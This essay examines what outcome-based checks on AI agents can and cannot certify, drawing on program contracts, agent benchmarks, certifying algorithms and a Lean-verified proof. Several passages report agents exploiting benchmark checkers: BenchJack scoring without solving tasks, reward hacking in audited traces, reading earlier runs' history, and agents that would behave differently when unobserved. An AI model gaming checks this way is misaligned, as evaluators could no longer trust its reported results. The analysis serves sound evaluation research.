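# What checking an agent's outcomes can and cannot certify about its behavior

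## End states, traces and contracts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools such as a booking system or a command line, and uses the results to choose the next action. The usual way to test an agent is to give it a task, let it finish, and inspect what it leaves behind. If the task was to book a flight, the test checks whether a booking now exists. These tests are easy to run, and an agent cannot pass them just by claiming to have succeeded, but they don't show how the agent reached the result. Computer scientists studied the gap between a program's result and its behavior for decades before anyone built such agents, and much of their work applies to agents with little change.

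The environment is whatever the agent can act on, such as a database, a directory of files or a code repository. Its state is its condition at one moment. A run is one execution of an agent on one task. It begins with the environment in an initial state, and the end state is the environment's state when the run stops. The trace is the recorded sequence of states, actions and observations in a run, where an observation is anything a tool or a user sends back to the agent. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) makes the same distinction, but calls the trace the "transcript" and the end state the "outcome". For example, an agent may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

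Some effects of an agent's actions arrive after the run stops, so evaluators have to choose when to score the result. A refund, for example, can take a week to reach a card. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, point out that evaluators commonly score the state at the stopping point even though later events can still change the result. They replayed fixed agent actions against operations with various delays, and for every operation with a nonzero delay, the label at the stopping point differed from the final one. Earlier runs can also affect the initial state. In the same experiment, a delayed write from one run changed the next run's score when the two shared an environment, and a verified reset removed the effect. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. If the environment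 is reset cleanly and no effects are pending, the initial and final states are well defined, but what happened between them remains uncertain.

### Preconditions, postconditions and contracts

The standard notation for what a program should achieve dates from 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the triple

P {Q} R

Q is a program, P is its precondition and R its postcondition. The triple means that if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q completes. Hoare's worked example is division by repeated subtraction. To divide x by y, set the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0; then, as long as y ≤ r, subtract y from r and add 1 to q. With x = 7 and y = 2 the remainder goes 7, 5, 3, 1 while the quotient goes 0, 1, 2, 3. Hoare proved that

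true {Q} ¬(y ≤ r) ∧ x = r + y × q

which is to say that from any starting values (the precondition "true" demands nothing) the program ends with a remainder smaller than y, and with numbers that add up to x again.

Hoare called this a necessary but not sufficient condition for the program's correctness. One reason it isn't sufficient is that it doesn't guarantee the program will finish. If y is 0, subtracting it never makes r smaller and the loop runs forever, but the triple still holds because it covers only runs that finish. Computer scientists call this partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that the program finish. This gap matters less for agents than it did for Hoare, since an evaluator can stop a run after a fixed number of steps and score whatever state it has reached.

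The other gap is that the postcondition refers only to final values. A program that ignores its input and sets x, r and q to 0 and y to 1 satisfies Hoare's postcondition without dividing anything. To exclude this program, the postcondition has to relate the final values to the initial ones.

The programming language Eiffel has a notation for that comparison. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains the thinking behind it with a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it within four hours, and owes nothing if the package is too heavy or the client hasn't paid. In software the client is the code that calls a routine and the supplier is the routine. The bank account in Eiffel's *ET*, part of the language's tutorial, has a deposit routine with this contract, slightly shortened:

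```
deposit (sum)
    require     sum >= 0
    ensure      deposit_count = old deposit_count + 1
                balance = old balance + sum
invariant       balance = all_deposits.total
```

The word "old" refers to a value on entry to the routine. If the account holds $100 and the caller deposits $50, the routine must leave $150 and a count one higher than before. If it leaves $140 instead, the routine has a bug. A caller that tries to deposit −$50 violates the precondition, so the bug is in the caller. The invariant applies to the account throughout its life, though Eiffel tests it only when a routine starts and when it ends.

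So a deposit routine could add $70, take $20 away, and record a single deposit of $50, and it would satisfy every line of the contract even though the account briefly held too much. The contract also has no frame condition, which is a clause that limits what an operation may change, so the routine could alter the owner's address or any other account at the bank without violating the contract.

Hoare's logic and Eiffel also allow assertions at intermediate points. But a programmer has to place those at known points in the program text, and an agent has no such text, because the language model picks the steps as it goes. For the same reason, nobody can prove a triple about an agent the way Hoare proved his, by reasoning from the program to all of its runs. In practice, evaluators test only the postcondition, one run at a time.

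### Outcome checks on AI agents

An outcome check is a test whose result depends only on the initial state and the end state, which includes any final output. If a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the check is a function c(s₀, sₙ) that returns pass or fail. The deposit postcondition has this form, with "old balance" taken from s₀ and "balance" from sₙ.

Customer-service agents offer a clean case. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, simulated two service desks, one for a shop and one for an airline. The airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets a written policy and 13 tools, six of which can write to the database, and a second language model plays the customer from an instruction that the agent never sees. When the conversation is over, a script computes the reward

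r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to an expected one and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's replies contain certain strings. In one shop task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, can do only one of these, and asks what each would save. The agent passes if the database ends up as it would after that one return and the replies contain "54.04" and "41.64". It may look up whatever it likes along the way. (Strictly, the replies are spread over the conversation, but since the script only asks whether the strings occur somewhere, they can count as output.)

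This works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' instructions until they could find no more ambiguity, and ran each shop task more than 40 times with one agent to find tasks that were failing because of flaws in the task itself. Agents can still reach good end states that nobody specified. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, because it found a policy loophole that gave the customer a better result.

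The opposite error matters more for this argument, and Yao and colleagues acknowledged it. They wrote that a reward of 1 might be necessary but not sufficient for a successful episode, since the agent might issue a return without the explicit confirmation the policy requires. Hoare made nearly the same remark about his division program. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) call this scoring method final-state evaluation in *A Matter of TASTE*, and note that τ-bench supports extra checks on the agent's actions but most tasks leave them out of the main reward. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) distinguishes whether the task ended correctly, which the τ² score measures, from whether the agent followed the protocol.

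Coding benchmarks can't compare the end state with one expected state, because many different edits can fix the same bug. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 problems that users reported in 12 Python projects on GitHub, each with the fix that the project's developers accepted. The model receives the report and the code, and produces a patch, a file listing the lines to change. A script applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 more check that older functions still work. If the patch applies and every test passes, the task counts as resolved.

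Both scripts are outcome checks. In τ-bench, the script compares every record in the end state, while in SWE-bench, the tests exercise the finished code at only a limited number of points. Neither script examines the trace, so a patch gets the same score whether the agent reached it by reading the module carefully or by blind trial and error.

There are good reasons to score this way. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designer didn't anticipate, and recommends in general that evaluators grade what the agent produced, "not the path it took". I̶n̶ 

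the same guide, though, a sample grader for a refund task also requires a call to a tool named verify_identity. That requirement concerns the trace, so by the definition above it is no longer an outcome check. Presumably the guide includes it because a support agent's path is only partly free: there are many acceptable ways to talk to a customer, and fewer acceptable ways to hand out money.

The questions a pass leaves open also matter more as passes become common. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a later version of the coding benchmark, rose from 40% to above 80% in one year, and Keren and colleagues measured Gemini-3-Flash at 0.82 to 0.94 on τ²-bench. An outcome check separates passing runs from failing ones but can't distinguish among the passing runs, so it provides less information when nearly all runs pass.

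### Seven runs that pass

An invented example, similar to the τ-bench airline, shows how much passing runs can differ. A customer has two bookings: R1, a $120 flight to Boston, and R2, a $300 flight to another city. The customer asks the airline's agent to cancel the Boston flight but doesn't give a booking number. Under the airline's policy, the agent must check the customer's identity before any cancellation and send the refund to the original card. The tools enforce neither rule, so the agent can cancel a booking without checking anything and send the refund to any destination. This is realistic enough, since the airline policy that Yao and colleagues wrote warns the agent that it must check the cancellation rules because the software does not.

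At the start both bookings are active. The written postcondition has two clauses:

- R1 has the status "cancelled".
- The database records a refund of $120 for R1.

The database stores bookings and refunds, including where each refund went. It doesn't store who made a change or when, and it doesn't record identity checks or lookups. "Refunded" means that the database records the refund, so there is no need to wait for the card company.

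| Run | What happens | End state, compared with Run A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The agent checks identity, looks up both bookings, cancels R1 and refunds the card | (same run) |
| B | As in A, but the agent refunds the $120 to a voucher | Different refund destination |
| C | As in A, but the agent also cancels R2 | R2 cancelled |
| D | The agent cancels R1 and refunds the card, then checks identity | Identical |
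| E | The agent checks identity, sees two booking numbers, never looks up which one is the Boston flight, and picks R1 | Identical |
| F | After the run starts, but before the agent's cancellation call, the airline's own scheduled job cancels R1 and refunds the card; the agent's call changes nothing | Identical |
| G | The agent makes the same calls as in A, but would have skipped the identity check had it believed nobody would read the log | Identical |

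All seven runs satisfy the postcondition, but the airline would not want to treat them alike. In Run C, the customer has lost a $300 flight. In Run D, the identity check succeeded, but it came after the cancellation, so a stranger's request would also have gone through. If the agent in Run E picks at random, it cancels the wrong flight half the time. In Run F, the result is right, but the agent had no part in it. Nothing is wrong in Run G itself, and the concern is about other runs.

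The policy is arguably part of the contract even though the postcondition omits it. Meyer writes that general rules, such as laws and common business practices, belong implicitly to every contract of a given kind. The agent therefore owes it to the airline to follow the policy, but the script still checks only the two written clauses.

### Same endpoints, same verdict

A better postcondition would help for some of the seven, but there is a simple argument for where the improvement has to stop.

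If two runs start in the same state s₀ and end in the same state sₙ, an outcome check computes c(s₀, sₙ) for both and returns the same verdict, however detailed the check is. A language model acting as a judge might return different verdicts, but only by chance, since its input contains nothing about how the runs differed.

Cousot and Cousot (2004), in *Basic Concepts of Abstract Interpretation*, give the formal version, as an early step in a theory of how to reason about programs from partial information. They define a function that discards the middle of a trace:

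α(s₀ s₁ … sₙ) = ⟨s₀, sₙ⟩

A second function, γ, takes a set of such pairs and returns every trace whose endpoints form one of them, whatever its intermediate states. Applying α to a set of traces and then γ to the result returns the original traces and all others that share their endpoints. For Run A alone, the result includes A, D, E, F and G, as well as runs not yet listed, such as one in which the agent reads a stranger's booking along the way.

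The same paper works out which questions can still be answered without the intermediate states. The endpoints determine whether some run started in s and ended in s″, but they only sometimes settle whether such a run passed through s′. If no run has those endpoints, the answer is no. If one does, the endpoints can't show whether it went through s′. For the airline, s′ could be a moment when the agent has cancelled R1 but has not yet checked who is asking.

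A stricter check compares the whole database with the one that Run A leaves, as τ-bench does, instead of testing two clauses. Run B now fails because the refund record names a voucher, and Run C fails because R2 is no longer active. Both passed the earlier check only because its postcondition left out part of the end state. A clause naming the card would have caught Run B, and a frame condition protecting everything except R1 and its refund would have caught Run C. Runs D, E, F and G still pass, and for this initial state no outcome check that accepts Run A can be stricter.

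An end-state check could tell Runs D, E and F from Run A if the state recorded more of the path. A flag for "identity checked" would not be enough, since Runs A and D both end with the flag set. But suppose the database kept a log of every change and lookup, with a time and an author for each. Then the order of events would expose Run D, a missing lookup would expose Run E, and the author of the cancellation would expose Run F. The check would be reading a trace stored in the database, and the evaluator would also have to be sure that the agent couldn't edit it. The argument is about how much information the check receives, wherever that information is stored. A program that checks whether a trace follows a stated rule is a monitor, and its rule has to be right too. Run D would satisfy a rule that only required verify_identity to occur somewhere in the trace.

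Run G passes this check too. The agent made the same calls in the same order and saw the same things as in Run A, so the logs are identical. As with endpoints, any test that takes only the trace as input must give both runs the same verdict. The runs differ in what the agent would have done in a run that never took place.

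## What a passed check does establish

Suppose the airline's script returns "pass" but the airline doesn't know which of the seven runs it checked. The airline still knows that this run's end state satisfied the written postcondition, so R1 is cancelled and the database records the $120 refund.

This conclusion holds only if the checker read the true state and the agent could not influence the verdict except by changing that state. If either condition fails, the script can print "pass" while R1 is still active.

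The first proviso usually fails by accident. A script might query an hour-old backup of the database, or take the refund amount from the agent's closing message. It might also report no problems because it found no records to check. Suppose the airline adds a rule that refunds may go only to the original card, and a script searches the refund records for violations. A run with no refund records passes, even if the agent did nothing.

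In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) call a check vacuous if it passes whenever the thing it should examine is missing. They studied agent harnesses, the software that runs an agent and decides when it has finished, and found 47 defective checks in their own catalogue, in code that had already shipped and passed review. With a vacuous check, an agent could delete the file it was supposed to work on and get full marks for an empty submission. One of their checks was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from the citations it already had, so it never examined an invented case from an unfamiliar series of law reports. Benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that a faulty scoring path can produce a misleading score even if the agent did nothing strategic.

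A simple precaution is to run the check on an empty submission and on the untouched initial state, and confirm that it fails on both. SWE-bench does part of this by requiring that at least one test for each task fail before the developers' fix is applied. The precaution doesn't work for tasks where the correct end state is the initial state. For example, if a customer asks to cancel but isn't entitled to, an agent that crashes immediately leaves the same database as one that explains the rule.

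### When the result is all one needs

Deciding by hand whether 8,633 is prime is tedious, but someone given the factors 89 and 97 can show that it isn't with one multiplication. The product is the same whether the person who supplied the factors used a clever method, guessed, or copied them from a table. An outcome check is enough here because the user wants only the factors, and the search for them affected nobody. Cancelling a flight is different because the agent's steps can do harm.

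Computer scientists call this approach result checking, and Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, gave it a theory. Take a program P that is supposed to compute a function f, and an input x₀. Their checker may use random numbers and may run P on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x₀) with high probability.
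- If P(x₀) is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.

If P(x₀) is right but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. Acceptance is therefore evidence about P(x₀) but doesn't show whether P is right on other inputs. *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues, 2007) contrasts this input-by-input approach with verifying the full program.

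The checker's job gets easier if the program also returns a witness, meaning extra output that proves the answer correct. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, survey programs of this kind and know of more than a hundred. The program takes an input x and returns an answer y with a witness w. If φ is the precondition and ψ the postcondition, the checker tests a condition W for which

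φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) ⇒ ψ(x, y)

W has to be easy to test, and a user has to be able to see why the implication holds.

Their first example is whether a graph is bipartite, meaning its points can be colored with two colors so that every line joins points of different colors. A host with two dinner tables and a list of pairs of guests who mustn't sit together has the same problem. Suppose the pairs are Ann–Ben, Ben–Cho, Cho–Dev and Dev–Ann. The program answers "yes", and its witness is a seating plan with Ann and Cho at one table and Ben and Dev at the other. The checker goes through the four pairs and confirms that each is split between the tables.

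If we add the pair Ann–Cho, the answer becomes "no", and a seating plan can't show that. The witness is now the loop Ann–Ben–Cho–Ann. If Ann sits at the first table, Ben has to sit at the second and Cho at the first with Ann, which the new pair rules out. Any loop with an odd number of pairs leads to the same contradiction, because the guests along it have to alternate between tables. The checker only confirms that the pairs are on the list, that they form a closed loop, and that there is an odd number of them.

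The program finds its witness by seating one guest anywhere, putting that guest's enemies at the other table, putting their enemies back at the first, and so on, recording who caused each placement. If two enemies end up at the same table, it uses the record to trace each of them back to the first guest, and the two trails together with that pair form an odd loop. The host only needs to know why an odd loop makes the seating impossible, not how the program found the loop or the theorem that every impossible list contains one.

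Checkers like this can be much shorter than the programs they check. In LEDA, a library of algorithms that Mehlhorn and Näher began in 1989, a program for one matching problem has 280 lines and its checker has 26. The program that tests whether a graph is planar (can be drawn without crossing lines) has 900 lines and its checker has 130. An earlier LEDA planarity test wrongly rejected some planar graphs because of a mistake in the code, even though the algorithm was known to be correct.

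Proving a program correct for all inputs would rule out such mistakes, but it takes a lot of work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey of these methods, cites a 1,000-line compiler optimization whose proof took 10,000 lines and more than a person-year. Checking each answer takes far less work and covers only the runs that happen.

The seating example also shows how the second proviso can fail. A program that crossed Ann–Cho off the list could return the old seating plan, and a checker that used the altered list would accept it. McConnell and colleagues suggest that the checker either keep a private copy of the input or prevent or monitor every change to it. With either safeguard, the user no longer has to trust the program, because an answer with a valid witness is right even if somebody has tampered with the program.

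### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel does the checking.

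So the 17 million lines are a witness, and the kernel is its checker. The proof is equally valid whether Alpöge and Claude found it by luck or after a thousand failed attempts. That leaves the formal statement, the axioms and the checker to inspect.

The statement comes first because a kernel can confirm only that a proof establishes what the Lean code states. People must judge whether that code means what mathematicians mean. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An error like this is easier to notice than a true statement that is weaker than the intended one, because a false statement has no valid proof.

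For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge used the definition in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which experts had already vetted. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the first formal version lacked the exception for s = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean has to assign it one. If that value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The assigned value is about −0.977, so the omission was harmless.

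In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release. They put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

A Lean author can declare any statement as an axiom, so a file that simply assumed the Riemann hypothesis would compile without errors. Rubinstein (2026) therefore listed the axioms behind the release's five main theorems in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and found only Lean's three standard ones. The five theorems include the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized hypothesis for a related family of functions. Sutherland (2026) got the same list of axioms in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

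The checker itself can be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, accepted it because of a bug. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a reduced version of the problem.

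By November there were better checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so a bug in its checking algorithm can't let a contradiction through. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, acknowledges that one still has to trust that set theory is consistent and that the compiler and runtime work. (Lean's official kernel also accepted the proof about con-leche.) Another checker, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language. It guards against compiler and runtime bugs, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in both languages' compilers or runtimes.

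Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 modules of the proof, replayed each through Lean's kernel, and had nanoda check the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on. None of these steps produced an error. When colleagues of Alpöge posted a 76,000-line version on November 25, six kernels accepted it too. Sutherland's log records that two older checkers couldn't handle one construction in the proof and returned no verdict. This bears on the first proviso, because a vacuous check would have passed the proof.

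The communities also dealt with the second proviso by running their checks on an export of the proof, a data file in which any malicious code from the original sources could no longer run. It's hard to think of a better-supported pass. The theorem is proved, but people don't yet have a full explanation they can follow. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still takes thirteen hypotheses as given and relies on the Lean code for them.

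### Checks the agent can reach

Agent benchmarks have mostly lacked this kind of separation. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an auditing system that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score on a benchmark without doing its tasks. BenchJack was applied to ten popular benchmarks covering software engineering, web navigation, desktop computing and terminal use, and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. It found 219 distinct flaws in all, many of which arise because the evaluator relies on something the agent can change.

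Wang and colleagues then alternated between attacking and repairing four benchmarks. The share of vulnerable tasks fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld had no vulnerable tasks left after three rounds. This is encouraging, but they had picked these four benchmarks because the designs had no fatal flaws. The share also includes only tasks that BenchJack could still exploit, and a stronger attacker might find more.

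An insecure check doesn't mean that every pass is false, since an agent may solve the task honestly without touching the hole. Shao and colleagues separate three questions: whether a shortcut was within reach, whether the agent used it, and whether it earned credit for doing so. They measure the damage as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

which is the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In their paired comparisons G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. They audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks, and on one of these, Frontier Science, they found evidence of exposed shortcuts and reward hacking (raising the score without doing the intended work) in 67.0% of the traces.

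An evaluator with an insecure check therefore has to read traces to find out which passes to believe, and loses the main convenience of checking outcomes. It seems better to secure the check beforehand. For the airline, this means the agent can write to bookings and refunds but not to the script, the expected values or the place where the verdict is recorded.

### From one pass to future runs

A theorem needs proving only once, but the airline wants its agent to cancel bookings correctly tomorrow as well. A single pass is weak evidence of that. To see how weak, let p be the probability that a run fails the check, and suppose that runs are independent and p doesn't change. The probability of n passes in a row is

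(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a long streak is unlikely. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which the streak would have a probability of just 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Passes, no failures | Exact 95% upper bound on p | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | (too few runs) |
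| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

One pass rules out only an agent that fails more than 95% of the time. Three hundred passes put the failure rate below 1%, but an airline with 10,000 cancellations a day could still have almost 100 failures daily. These figures cover only failures of the written check, so an agent that always behaved as in Run D, cancelling first and checking identity afterwards, would also pass all 300 times.

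The bound depends heavily on both assumptions. Independence fails if runs share an environment, as they did in Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment. It also fails, less obviously, if an evaluator runs one task 300 times, because the result is then little evidence about other tasks. The bound covers future customers only if the tested requests are a random sample of the requests those customers will make. Conditions change whenever the airline updates the model or a tool, or when fraudsters discover the service. Some agents also behave differently when they detect a test.

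Bhardwaj and colleagues ran into the problem while measuring their own checks. They damaged finished work in 209 ways that should have made the checks fail, and the checks caught all 209. Their formula, which is slightly more cautious than the rule of three, put the rate of wrong acceptances at no more than 1.8%. The calculation was correct, but they had used the same collection of defects to repair the checks, so the 209 cases no longer represented future defects. When they froze the checks and introduced a new family of defects, the rate was 23.3%.

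Checker errors also loosen the bound on the agent's failure rate, p. If the check wrongly accepts a random fraction α of bad runs, it detects failures at a rate of only p(1 − α), so n passes bound p at about 3/(n(1 − α)). With α at 23.3%, 300 passes give a bound of 1.3% instead of 1%.

Yao and colleagues introduced a related measure, pass^k, with τ-bench. It is the probability that an agent passes the same task in all of k independent runs, averaged over tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%. Another agent might always pass nine tasks in ten and always fail the tenth. Its average on single runs is also 90%, and so is its pass^8. The second agent is more useful to the airline, which can route the tasks it always fails to a person. To estimate pass^k from n runs of a task with c passes, an evaluator computes the share of all groups of k runs in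 which every run passed, C(c, k)/C(n, k). With nine passes in ten runs and k = 2, that is 36 of 45 pairs, or 80%.

For a proof search, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, usually written pass@k. If each attempt has a 1% chance, 500 independent attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one proof. By the same calculation, a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs has a 99.3% chance of accepting at least one of 500 bad attempts. Real checkers don't err at random like this, but a long search can also find a bug that consistently accepts certain bad proofs. A checker therefore has to be more reliable when an agent gets more attempts.

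Testing can support claims of failure rates like 1% or 0.1%, but it can't practically establish very low ones. Butler and Finelli made this point in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aircraft control and similar systems commonly aim for less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, and a thousand copies running in parallel would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli argued that running several separately written versions and taking a vote doesn't solve the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently takes about as much testing. The Collatz file, which got past two separately written kernels, is a small example of why independence can't be assumed.

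Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a streak of successes allows one to predict. Suppose that before any testing every value of p seems equally likely. After n passes, the probability that the next m runs all pass is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With n = m = 300 this is 301/601, so a clean record of 300 runs gives about a 50% chance of another 300 without a failure. Someone with good prior reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but the extra confidence comes from those reasons and not from the test.

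Checking every live run reduces the reliance on prediction. McConnell and colleagues list this among the advantages of certifying algorithms: the user can test the program on every input it receives, without knowing the right answer in advance. The airline could likewise run its script after each real cancellation, and would then depend less on the agent's failure rate and more on the script's. But the script runs after the agent has acted. A host can throw away a bad seating plan, but by the time the airline learns that its agent cancelled the wrong flight, it may have sold the seat to someone else.

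## When the specification says less than was meant

The airline's script could read the true database, resist tampering and still pass 3,000 runs in a row in which every customer got a voucher instead of money. The agent would be repeating Run B, and the mistake would be in the airline's specification.

For a given initial state, let W be the set of end states that the written specification accepts, and M the set that its author meant to accept. Either set can contain states that the other lacks.

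| | The author meant to accept the state | The author meant to reject it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The check passes | Correct pass | False pass (W − M) |
| The check fails | False failure (M − W) | Correct failure |

A specification is incomplete if W − M contains any state, because its author then had a requirement in mind that isn't in the text. The airline meant refunds to go to the original card, so Run B's end state is in W − M. Run C's is too, because the written clauses don't mention R2. Runs A and D to G share an end state that is in both W and M.

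The airline's script can also be too strict. Suppose the accounting system sometimes records a $120 refund as $100 for the fare and $20 for tax. The customer gets the same money on the same card, but a script that searches for a single $120 record fails the run. This end state is in M − W. The same script can also be too loose if it accepts vouchers.

### Sorting a list

Sorting is the usual textbook example. Given the list [3, 1, 2, 1], a sorting program should return [1, 1, 2, 3]. An obvious postcondition is that the output is in order, meaning no element is larger than one that comes after it. The empty list satisfies this, since it has no elements. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input doesn't help much. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* gives a short loop that overwrites the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on, which keeps its length and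 is always in order.

What's missing is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. *Loop invariants* (2012), a survey of how programmers reason about loops, gives both requirements in Eiffel's notation:

```
ensure      perm (a, old a)
            sorted (a)
```

Here "perm" means that the two arrays contain the same elements, each the same number of times. Without the count, [1, 2, 3] would be an acceptable answer for [3, 1, 2, 1]. For a list of numbers, these two lines allow exactly one output. But if the program sorts bookings by price, they allow two $120 bookings to come out in either order, so an author who wants the older booking first has to add that to the specification.

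Mistakes like this can be hard to see in formal notation. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether language models can write programs together with proofs of their correctness, includes a specification for sorting a list and removing duplicates. Apart from the ordering, it requires that for every x,

x is in the result ⇔ (x is in the input, and the result contains x exactly once)

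A language model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input, and the proof checker accepted it. The specification said that a value is in the result if and only if it is in the input and appears exactly once in the result. An empty result satisfies this because both sides of the condition are false for every value. A program could drop any values and still pass, as long as it kept the rest in order and without repeats. The specification's author presumably meant to require separately that a value is in the result if and only if it is in the input, and that no value appears twice.

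### A test suite is a sample

When a coding agent repairs a program, the end state is the repaired code. The requirement covers every valid input to that code:

for every valid input x, Q(x, P(x))

A test suite checks whether a program P satisfies the postcondition Q at a finite number of inputs, x₁ to xₖ, so W contains every program that gets those k inputs right. If the only tests for a sorting program are [2, 1] and [3, 1, 2], a program can pass by storing those two answers and returning an empty list for everything else.

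Tests are rarely a random sample of inputs, either. Developers usually write them to exercise their own fix, so the rule of three gives no bound on how often the code fails on other inputs. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Django, a Python web framework, in which the code passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the developers' fix converts it. Their test used only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches from coding agents left out the conversion and passed.

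In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches that three coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had screened by hand. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the tests in each project, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed at least one.

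They then built a tool, PatchDiff, to find inputs on which an agent's patch and the developers' fix behave differently. PatchDiff selects functions that lead to the patched code and that the project's own tests call directly. It then prompts a language model to write tests for these functions that pass under one patch and fail under the other. To filter out tests with erratic results, PatchDiff runs each test 20 times under both patches and keeps only those that pass every time under one and fail at least once under the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches.

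A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. In a certain mode, creating an ordinary point caused an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch turned off the check in that mode, which allowed ordinary points but also points with imaginary coordinates. An undecided case came from Matplotlib, a plotting library that crashed when a user saved a certain kind of figure. The developers' patch and the agent's patch both stopped the crash. After reloading the figure, the program could still use the figure's drawing canvas with the developers' patch but not with the agent's. The bug report didn't specify either behavior.

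From the sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, counting the undecided patches as acceptable. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the estimate would be about 31%. The true figure could be higher than either estimate, because PatchDiff finds only some of the differences.

Yu and colleagues tried to strengthen the tests. They had language models write tests for untested code near each fix. Then they had the models write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to reject those. Across 30 agents, the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests (19.78%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

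Yu and colleagues describe the rejected patches as incorrect, but a stronger test can also reject a valid alternative to the developers' fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that they found new tests tied to particular behavior of that fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and had to revise or remove them before the main evaluation. The 19.78% figure therefore depends partly on how well they caught such tests.

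### Checks that reject good work

SWE-bench's original tests have the same fault. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insist on details of the implementation that a correct fix doesn't need.
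- In 18.8%, they test for features that the task description doesn't mention.
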